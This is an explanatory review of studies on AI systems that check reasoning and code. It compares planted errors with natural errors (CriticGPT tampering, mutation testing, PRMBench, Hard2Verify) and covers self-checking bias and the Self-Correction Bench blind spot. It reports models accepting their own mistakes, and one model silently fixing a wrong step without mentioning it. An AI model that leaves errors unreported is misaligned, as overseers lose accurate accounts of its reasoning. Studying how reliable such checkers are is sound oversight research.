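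GPT-4o's gap is harder to explain away. In the natural GSM8K traces, it classified about 32% of the wrong steps correctly. If Qwen2.5 7B accepted nearly all the correct steps in the planted set too, then correct steps make up at most about 54% of that set, and GPT-4o must have classified at least 46% of the wrong steps there correctly. Part of this difference could still come from the mix of wrong steps, because in the natural traces GPT-4o recognised 48% of fresh mistakes but only 13% of the steps that relied on an earlier mistake.

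The problems also differ, since the natural errors come from problems that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong and the planted ones from problems that it got right. Any test that plants errors in a model's correct solutions favours problems that the model can solve, which other models will probably find easier too. A fairer comparison would use problems that the model solves only some of the time, so that both kinds of error could come from the same problem.

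The number of mistakes in each trace can have the opposite effect. Lim and colleagues made sure each edited trace contained exactly one planted error, while PERL's labels include 764 fresh mistakes, nearly two for each of its 404 flawed traces. If a checker only has to reject the whole trace, each additional mistake gives it another chance to catch one.

Results on planted errors were a better guide to how the checkers ranked on natural errors than to what they scored. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the top three on both kinds of error, and Qwen2.5 7B came last on both. Llama 3.1 8B ranked fourth on natural errors but sixth on planted ones.

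Testing on planted errors can also understate how much a method improves error detection. Mukherjee and colleagues had checkers pick out the earlier steps that each step depends on, then judge the step using those alone. On MATH, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 points on natural errors but only 8 on planted ones. On GSM8K, the gain was 11 points for both.

### Bugs that people planted to be missed

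The CriticGPT study is old for this field, but it shows how planted errors can be too hard. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model to write comments on code. Much of the training data came from a process they call tampering, in which contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.

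The contractors also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for themselves and for the critics. They updated the critic twice during the project, so the contractors checked later bugs against a better one.

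The natural bugs used for comparison came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had given a low score and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem. Human reviewers found the planted bugs harder to catch, and they were also more severe on average.

Natural bugs may be harder to catch than this comparison suggests, because it included only those that somebody had already noticed. The same study contains evidence that raters miss many problems. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not about programming, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to look again, and in 24% of those cases people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing a critique, 6% received a similarly poor rating.

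Natural bugs can also be too hard for a critic. In another experiment, the researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired a working solution with a failing one. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model didn't help them significantly, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The difficulty of both natural and planted bugs therefore depends heavily on how the researchers select them.

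Training on planted bugs also changed what the critic looked for. Relative to ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT without an added search step did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The comparison is rough because raters judged whether a critique mentioned the known bug when the bug was planted, but whether it covered every clear and severe problem when the bugs were natural.

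A test on planted bugs would therefore have overstated how much the training helped with real code. The planted bugs were still useful for training. With the search step, which looks for longer critiques that still score well, CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs too. Critics trained without the tampered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

This result is better than that of the small models trained on planted arithmetic errors. Model size may explain some of the difference. So may the variety of the bugs, since people invented them one at a time instead of drawing them from six types. The training methods also differed, since CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques instead of imitating a fixed correction.

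### Signs of tampering

Odd wording or a sudden change of style can give a planted error away to a checker that doesn't understand what is wrong.

McAleese and colleagues looked for such signs by training classifiers to predict whether code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, so the edits probably left no obvious marks. Larger models did steadily better, but they may have been recognising signs of editing or finding the bug itself, which is also good reason to think the code was tampered with. Adding harmless edits by the same contractors would separate the two explanations. If the classifier also flagged those, it would be recognising the editing and not the bug.

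The critics didn't seem to depend on the signs the classifier used. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Older evidence from software testing

Software engineers have argued about artificial errors for decades. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Engineers then count how many of the changed versions, called *mutants*, their tests catch. The method is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

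Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real bugs in a program from the European Space Agency. Random sets of 100 tests caught an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs. In seven smaller programs with hand-planted bugs, similar sets caught 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the planted bugs.

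The reason is similar to the one in the CriticGPT case. The people who assembled the hand-planted bugs had discarded about 38% of the original set because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. Andrews and colleagues therefore trusted the rule-made bugs more, although they had only one program with real bugs to support that view.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) got a more mixed result in a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, which collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. For 17%, the researchers could not think of a suitable rule that would produce a related mutant. The remaining 10% needed new or stronger rules. One of these bugs came from code that searched for the first dot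 in a name instead of the last.

Researchers also dispute how far success on mutants predicts success on real bugs. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues attribute much of the reported correlation to test suite size. A larger suite tends to catch more mutants and more real bugs, so the two rates can rise together even if mutants are poor substitutes.

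Even the favourable results may not apply to a language model that checks reasoning. A software test runs the code and checks its behaviour, so how strange an edit looks can't affect the result, but a language model reads the text and may be more likely to flag a step that looks implausible.

Most of the bugs in these studies were also human mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faulty algorithms. Models also make some mistakes that the standard mutation rules would not produce. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted the bugs in 333 faulty pieces of Python code from three early code models into ten patterns. One pattern is adding features that nobody requested. For example, when OpenAI's Codex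 had to write a function that returned a list of option flags, it also sorted them, which made the output wrong. The standard rules replace constants and operators, change conditions or delete statements, but none of them adds an unwanted feature.

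## Does a model treat its own mistakes differently from another's?

Yes, a model treats its own mistakes differently, for two reasons. A checker can miss a mistake because it would make the same one, which is a *shared error*. A model can also leave a mistake uncorrected only because it appears in the model's own part of the conversation, which is an effect of *attribution*.

Tests of checkers mostly measure whether a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The tester puts the reasoning trace into a prompt, so even a model checking its own solution reads it as text from a user. Whether a model treats the text as its own matters when it has to notice a mistake partway through its own reply, as it must whenever it reasons at length.

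### Checking relatives and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks. Each model then checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

The researchers wanted to know how much a checker improves on the source it filters. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. If the source is right with probability *a*, and the checker has detection rate *D* and accepts a share *A* of the correct solutions:

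Gain = *aA* / (*aA* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *D*)) − *a*

In the earlier example of a source that is right 90% of the time, the gain was about 6.5 points with a detection rate of 68% and 1.4 points with a rate of 17%.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking solutions from another model family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families.

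Two features of this comparison make models seem worse at catching their own mistakes than they are. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any checker, so strong models had little to gain from checking themselves. The mistakes also differed in how hard they were to catch. A strong model that checks itself sees only a strong model's mistakes, while its average for other families includes many mistakes by weak models, which Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch.

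Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains are also small because some models already check their work while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can find, those left are mostly ones it can't, so a second look by the same model would add little even if it had no bias towards its own work.

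The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using 12 models. The checker accepted more wrong solutions the more its own solutions resembled the source's, even when the two models came from different families. Shared habits of reasoning would explain this. But models that solve most problems correctly probably write similar solutions too, so similarity may partly reflect how strong the source is.

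Checking also improved results more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual questions. A checker can test a proposed Sudoku solution without being able to find one, but it can't confirm an obscure fact it doesn't know.

### Gemini's proofs, checked by Gemini and by GPT-5

A tester needs several models to check the same mistakes, so that the effect of a mistake's difficulty can be separated from the effect of whether the checker made it. *Hard2Verify* allows this on a small scale, because the three models that wrote its solutions also served as checkers.

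Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's mistakes. Gemini's low detection rate on its own solutions is therefore not enough to show that it has particular trouble detecting its own mistakes. Showing an additional effect of self-checking would require Gemini's detection rate to fall more than GPT-5's when both models check Gemini's mistakes instead of GPT-5's.

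Both models also accepted their own correct steps more often than each other's. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Self-checking can therefore reduce false alarms, which a detection rate doesn't measure. A model's own way of arguing may be easier for it to follow.

Pandit and colleagues also find it somewhat encouraging that, on most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a checker that accepts every step would match the solving rate without finding any mistakes, because it is right about every correct step. To beat that rate, a checker only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

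The evidence from older and smaller models is also mixed. PaLM 2 outscored GPT-3.5-Turbo on traces that PaLM 2 had written, while the small models trained by Wu, Kapur and colleagues often missed mistakes made by near copies of themselves.

### How often models are wrong in the same way

Studies of question answering show more directly that different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of such questions, though their developers have announced no connection between the two models. That pair is extreme, but in general more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, especially when both models were accurate.

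*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. Some of the unanimous answers may be correct and the answer key wrong, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

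These studies show that models produce the same wrong answers. They don't show that a model accepts such an answer when it reads another model's argument for it. Gorbett and colleagues come closer by having pairs of models judge the same claims. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

Share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

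The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from shared error. In an invented example, each model accepts 20% of the false claims, and with a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts 10% reduces the overlap to 6.3%.

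The researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, with reasoning turned off. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This result makes an unrelated checker look much less valuable than Lu and colleagues found. However, the models in Lu's study read whole solutions, while those in Gorbett's judged short claims that none of them had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's text. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a checker from another company is independent. They also cite Kohli (2026), where a panel of nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent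 information as two votes.

### The same mistake in the user's turn and the model's

To isolate the effect of attribution, a tester has to keep the mistake the same and change only who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) does this using the hidden markers that indicate to a chat model who wrote each part of a conversation.

In Tsui's simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. One version puts the question and the answer in the user's message. The other moves the answer to the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The model corrected the 3 in the user's message, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it ended the reply there without comment.

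The benchmark has three sets of flawed answers:

- 286 trivial questions with a planted wrong answer
- 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake and carried it through to a wrong answer
- 448 solutions from PRM800K with natural errors by another model.

Tsui scored whether the model reached the right final answer in spite of the mistake. The *blind spot* is the proportional loss when the mistake moves from the user's turn to the model's:

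Blind spot = 1 − (success rate in the model's turn / success rate in the user's turn)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the mistake is the user's, but in only 28 when the same mistake is in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. A model that succeeds in 20 and 7 cases, respectively, has the same blind spot, although it is much worse at correcting both kinds of mistake. If a model never corrects the user's mistakes, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.

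The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively. The effect also appeared outside mathematics. On the shuffled-objects traces from BIG-Bench Mistake, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the flawed trace came from the user, and 9.6% when it was in the model's own turn.

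Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. These are the average success rates of the 14 models:

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school mathematics | PRM800K solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistake in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

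Overall, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these mistakes, but usually didn't start to without "Wait". Every answer in the benchmark is flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Some of the blind spot may come from where the mistake appears in the conversation rather than whose mistake it is. A model naturally stops after a complete answer, while a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. The models also hadn't written any of the text placed in their turns, so the benchmark tests how they treat text labeled as theirs, not text they actually wrote.

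### What suppresses the correction

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in several datasets used to train ordinary chat models contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while the typical examples in two datasets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170 such words.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all from outside mathematics. On the grade-school problems, the model's success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the mistake was in its own turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the mistake was in the user's. Both changes narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the improvement on the model's own mistakes.

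In another experiment, Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations in the two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed a mistake in its own turn. Llama's success rate on the same problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size to the activations had no effect. So the model represents whose turn it is in a way that affects correction, although this accounts for only part of the gap.

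Models trained to reason had small blind spots or none. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B did slightly better on grade-school problems when the mistake was in its own turn, 91.6% compared with 88.9%. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the 64.5% average describes them poorly.

### The case for borrowed mistakes

*Self-Correction Bench* contains a good argument for testing models on mistakes they didn't make. When a model fails to correct its own error, it may lack the necessary knowledge or may have failed to use it. If the model corrects the same error when it appears in the user's turn, it must have had the knowledge.

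The same comparison doesn't work with a model's own errors. Tsui collected solutions in which a model had made a mistake and not corrected it, so the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition. The formula would give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected even one of these errors in the user's turn.

Tsui therefore measured only the share of these errors that a model corrected when they were presented as the user's. It ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and type of problem. The samples were small, and the lowest figure represents about 6 of 138 errors.

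These rates are far below those for mistakes that weren't the model's own. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer in 57.6% of cases with another model's natural errors from PRM800K, but in only 6.4% of cases with its own errors from ProcessBench. The problems weren't matched, and the model had already failed on every problem in the ProcessBench sample. Without the two olympiad collections, its rate on its own errors was still only 12.5%.

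Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that attribution caused the model to miss them. A model that solves a problem only some of the time may succeed on the next attempt without noticing an error in the earlier solution. Asking the same models to solve the problems again without showing them the flawed solution would give a baseline.

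These small models left most of their own errors uncorrected under either label. Changing the label helped much more with planted mistakes, which the models were usually capable of fixing. A model can therefore have a large blind spot for planted mistakes even if attribution plays only a small part in its failure to correct its own.

### Reasoning models with altered reasoning

If reasoning models correct themselves as they go, they should recover when someone changes their reasoning halfway through. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on nine open reasoning models, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

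- add a correct step by another model
- paraphrase all the reasoning so far
- scatter random characters through the last step
- replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- add a wrong step
- insert an invented mathematical fact
- replace the last step with the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The model then continued from the altered trace eight times. The researchers counted it as robust if at least five attempts reached the right answer.

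Most models recovered almost every time, whichever change the researchers made. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and models recovered less often from early changes than from late ones. Recovery took extra reasoning, since adding a wrong step made traces 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models.

The models often expressed doubt just after a change, with phrases such as "Wait", but this didn't always mean they had found an error. In one example, a model questioned another model's correct step, then decided that it was right. Paraphrasing instead reduced the rate of doubtful sentences from the usual 15.3% to 7.6%, and it caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although the content stayed the same. The models seem to react partly to unfamiliar wording, which can reveal a planted mistake.

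Adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved recovery by less than one percentage point on the logic problems. This is consistent with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, which already produce such words on their own.

The source of the earlier reasoning made little difference. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when continuing altered traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 99.3% when continuing its own altered traces. The smaller model was robust on about two thirds of problems, whether the traces were its own or another model's.

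There are two reasons to be cautious about the high recovery rates. First, the models had already solved every problem, so they could redo a damaged step. They may be unable to do that where they make natural mistakes. Second, some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. In the paper's printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step gives the new number as 500 plus the original, and as 12 less than nine times the original. Both are correct, and the answer is 64, so a model has no error to recover from in a case like this.

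### Flawed beginnings by someone else

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to grade-school problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They altered the beginnings in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and compared the results with those for unaltered beginnings.

A false calculation did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 18 points on average. The effect depended heavily on the model:

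| Model | Correct beginning | False calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Changing the units lowered scores by about 9 points on average, but some of that drop may not be due to bad reasoning, because the altered quantities were still correct and many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by about 3 points and skipped steps by about 2, while irrelevant additions had almost no effect.

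Training might make small models more resistant to mistakes at the start of their reasoning. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B to continue from a first step into which GPT-4o mini had inserted one mistake. The step appeared in the model's own turn, and the model earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

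On 100 problems with flawed beginnings, the model trained on planted mistakes solved 24%, compared with 19% for a version trained without them and 20% for the original model. Both trained versions solved 41% of the ordinary problems. The researchers conclude that flawed examples teach a model to recover and that ordinary training makes it more vulnerable. The results are too uncertain to support either conclusion. Each score on the flawed problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance, and a 1-point difference is well within the error.

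### A right answer is not a report of the error

All these experiments on continuing from a mistake score the final answer, but a checker has to report what is wrong. A model can reach the right answer without reporting the mistake, or report the mistake and still get the answer wrong.

Three replies in *Fragile Thoughts* show the difference between getting the right answer and identifying the error. GPT-4o mini received the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, carried on from 54 and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash received 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo, replaced 89 with 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large received the same false subtraction and offered to review the solution for mistakes. It then used 33 and got the right answer, but never mentioned that 89 was wrong. Gemini and Mistral would score the same on final answers, although only Gemini pointed out the wrong step.

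Suppose a model continues from 100 flawed traces, with these results:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the mistake | 60 | 5 |
| Doesn't report it | 25 | 10 |

The model recovers from 85% of the mistakes but reports only 65% of them. If its job is to warn a human about bad reasoning, the 25 mistakes it corrected without reporting count as failures, and the 5 it reported but couldn't fix count as successes.

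Recovery can overstate a model's ability to detect errors, because the model can ignore the flawed step and solve the problem again. It can also understate that ability, because a model may see that a proof divides by zero without knowing how to prove the result.

The blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* has the same limitation. Tsui had a judge model record whether each model admitted the mistake when continuing its own turn, but the 64.5% average blind spot depends only on final answers, so it doesn't measure how much the detection rate falls.

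Von Recum and colleagues tested some of the same models on both recovering from errors and reporting them. QwQ-32B scored close to the maximum for recovery on the logic problems, which included Dyck languages and logical deduction, but only about 67% at locating the first error in BIG-Bench Mistake traces for those two puzzles. This gap doesn't isolate the difference between recovering and reporting, because the recovery problems were ones QwQ could already solve and naming the exact step is a stricter test. Still, its recovery rate would have greatly overestimated its error detection.

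## How should a test be built and read if the source changes the score?

A detection rate is an average over the mistakes that happen to be in the test. If a source *S* makes several types of error, the checker's overall rate is:

*D*(*S*) = Σ *w*(*S*, *t*) × *d*(*S*, *t*)

Here *w* is the share of the source's errors that belong to type *t*, and *d* is the checker's detection rate on those errors. Two sources can therefore give different scores because they make different types of error, or because errors of the same type are harder to find in one of them. For planted errors (*P*) and natural errors (*N*), the gap splits exactly into these two parts:

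*D*(*P*) − *D*(*N*) = Σ [*w*(*P*, *t*) − *w*(*N*, *t*)] × *d*(*P*, *t*) + Σ *w*(*N*, *t*) × [*d*(*P*, *t*) − *d*(*N*, *t*)]

The sum with the shares in brackets measures the change in mix, and the sum with the detection rates in brackets measures the change in detection rates within types.

In an invented test, 80% of the planted errors are arithmetic slips and 20% are unjustified steps. The model that the checker will meet in use makes these errors in the opposite proportions, and its errors of each type are also harder to find:

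| | Slips: share | Slips: detected | Unjustified steps: share | Unjustified steps: detected | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 80% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Planted errors, reweighted | 20% | 0.9 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Natural errors | 20% | 0.7 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.30 |

Reweighting means recalculating the planted score with the natural mix. This removes the 30 points that come from the change of mix, but not the remaining 20, because it keeps the planted detection rates. A tester who reported the reweighted score of 0.50 would still overstate the true rate by two thirds.

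How much of a gap in scores comes from a different mix of error types depends on how finely the tester divides the types. Suppose the checker finds 95% of slips that contradict a later step and 70% of slips carried through to the end. If four fifths of the planted slips contradict a later step and the rest are carried through, the checker finds 90% of the planted slips. If all the natural slips are carried through, it finds 70% of those. If the tester counts all slips as one type, the 20-point gap is a change within that type, but if the tester separates the two kinds, the whole gap comes from the mix. A large gap within a type may therefore mean that the types are too coarse.

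Even without knowing the natural mix of errors, a tester can sometimes tell that reweighting won't be enough, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, the software detected at least 70% of each of the eight planted kinds of error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. At least 26 points of the gap must come from natural errors that are harder to detect than planted errors of the same kind, or from kinds that nobody planted.

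### What a tester needs to know to reweight

Reweighting requires knowing the natural mix of error types, which is often unknown. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. Litvak spread the errors evenly across a list of types, and warns that real papers may contain a very different mix, perhaps with more of the errors that AI reviewers miss. Litvak proposes having experts classify the errors in a random sample of papers, then weighting the results by how common each type is.

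Litvak also considers a cheaper method, in which AI reviewers look for errors in real papers and the count is scaled up to allow for those they miss. If they catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, each error of that type they find in a real paper counts as ten. Litvak points out that this fails for types that no system catches, since there are no detections to multiply. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

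Another weakness of the shortcut is that it assumes natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type. In the invented example, suppose the model makes 1,000 errors, of which 200 are slips and 800 are unjustified steps, and the checker finds 140 of the slips and 160 of the unjustified steps. Dividing these counts by the detection rates for planted errors gives estimates of 156 slips and 400 unjustified steps. The tester would conclude that the checker had found 54% of 556 errors, when it had actually found 30% of 1,000. False alarms would distort the estimate further, and Litvak didn't measure them.

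Some types of natural error may also be missing from the planted set. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) sorts programming bugs into 23 types, and the default rules of two common mutation tools produce only 10 of them. They never produce, for example, the Python bug in which separate calls to a function accidentally share the same list. Reweighting cannot correct for missing types, but the tester can still put limits on the overall rate. If the missing types make up 30% of natural errors and the reweighted rate on the rest is 0.50, the overall rate lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

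Reweighting makes a score less certain when most of the weight falls on an error type with few examples. If the invented planted set contains 100 errors, only 20 are unjustified steps, and the standard error rises from about 3.5 points for the original score to about 9 points for the reweighted one. A tester who expects to reweight should plant many errors of the types that are likely to be common in use.

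### Whether the ranking of checkers survives

Changing the source can reverse the ranking of two checkers, even if only the mix of error types changes. Suppose checker A detects 90% of slips and 40% of unjustified steps, while checker B detects 80% and 60%. A leads by 80% to 76% on the planted mix, but B leads by 64% to 50% on the natural mix. A is ahead only if slips make up more than two thirds of the errors. If one checker were better on both types, no change of mix could reverse the ranking, although a change in the errors within each type still could.

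Good checkers seem to have different strengths. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether AI agents' work met lists of requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar overall scores, but their wrong verdicts overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A different selection of tasks could easily have changed their ranking.

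Five checkers appear both in PRMBench, which has planted errors, and in *Hard2Verify*, which has natural errors by frontier models. The *Hard2Verify* figures below are for judging every step:

| Checker | PRMBench score | *Hard2Verify* balanced accuracy | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 90.3 |
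| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 87.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 51.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 40.8 | 7.1 | 74.5 |

Seven of the ten possible pairs of checkers keep their order across the two tests, and three reverse it. In each reversal, the two checkers were within three points of each other on at least one of the tests. The general order carries over fairly well, but a small lead on one test is a poor predictor of which checker will lead on the other.

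Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B nearly tie on PRMBench but are 19 points apart on *Hard2Verify*. They reject almost the same share of wrong steps, so the gap doesn't show that Skywork's model is worse at finding frontier models' mistakes. About 18 of the 19 points come from correct steps, nearly half of which Skywork's model rejects. It rejects correct steps more often than wrong ones, so reversing all its verdicts would improve its score. Subtle mistakes alone can't explain that. One possible cause is a badly chosen threshold for converting its scores into verdicts.

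The tie on PRMBench is doubtful too. Skywork's model scored higher on redundant and circular steps (59.6 to 52.1 on average), while Qwen's scored higher on the four categories of unsound reasoning (71.0 to 68.5). Without the redundancy categories, which don't contain mistakes in the usual sense, Qwen's model would have been ahead. Song and colleagues also list a much lower score of 36.2 for Skywork's 7B model in a separate analysis, where it accepted only 30% of correct steps. If that figure is right, the two models did not tie.

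The two tests also use different metrics and problems, and Song and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 traces. Training data can also affect the comparison, because a checker trained on PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, has an advantage on PRMBench that it won't have elsewhere. Pisano and Navigli left such checkers out of their own PRMBench results.

Song and colleagues also had process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. The rank correlation between the models' success at this and their PRMBench scores was practically zero (−0.05). But all seven models chose a right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so there was little difference between them to predict. Choosing an answer also doesn't require a model to find the wrong step in a bad solution.

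Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models as code reviewers on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from public software projects. These are ordinary F1 scores:

| Reviewer | Planted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
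| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Haiku leads on both, but Minimax falls from second place to last. The scores on real bugs are so close to zero that their order may not mean much. Even the order on planted bugs was unstable, since GPT-5.4 mini came third in a separate run with 100 planted bugs.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the source from that of length. The median code change was 5 lines for planted bugs and 117 for real ones. Kumar and colleagues call length the dominant predictor of the score, but their counts imply that every change under 10 lines had a planted bug and every change over 50 lines had a real one. Only ten changes fall in between, eight planted and two real. The real bugs also had rougher labels, because a program labeled everything the developers changed in the fix as part of the bug. A reviewer could find the bug and still lose points for not flagging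 a formatting change.

### Design checks and what they rule out

A gap between two sources can have several explanations besides a real difference in how hard their mistakes are to find. A tester can rule out many of them when designing the test:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Use several sources on the same problems | One source simply had harder or longer problems |
| Report both rates separately for each source | False alarms or an average hide the difference |
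| Include harmless edits | The checker reacts to the editing, not the mistake |
| Train a classifier to recognise edited traces | The edits leave recognisable marks |
| Have experts label some natural errors by current models | The planted errors are unlike those met in use |

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a good example of the first two checks. They used the same problems for all 15 sources and gave the checkers four correct and four wrong solutions from each source whenever there were enough of both. This kept strong sources from being represented mainly by correct solutions and weak sources mainly by wrong ones. If each source contributes only a few flawed traces, separate rates will be imprecise, but combining them into a single figure would hide the problem without solving it.

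*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) applies the same idea to code that describes computer chips. Each of its 42 designs has a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a language model, and a version in which a rule changed a single operator. Twelve models reviewed one version at a time without running the code. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. They rejected the correct versions 22% of the time in one run and 21% in the other, so a general change in strictness doesn't explain the difference in missed bugs.

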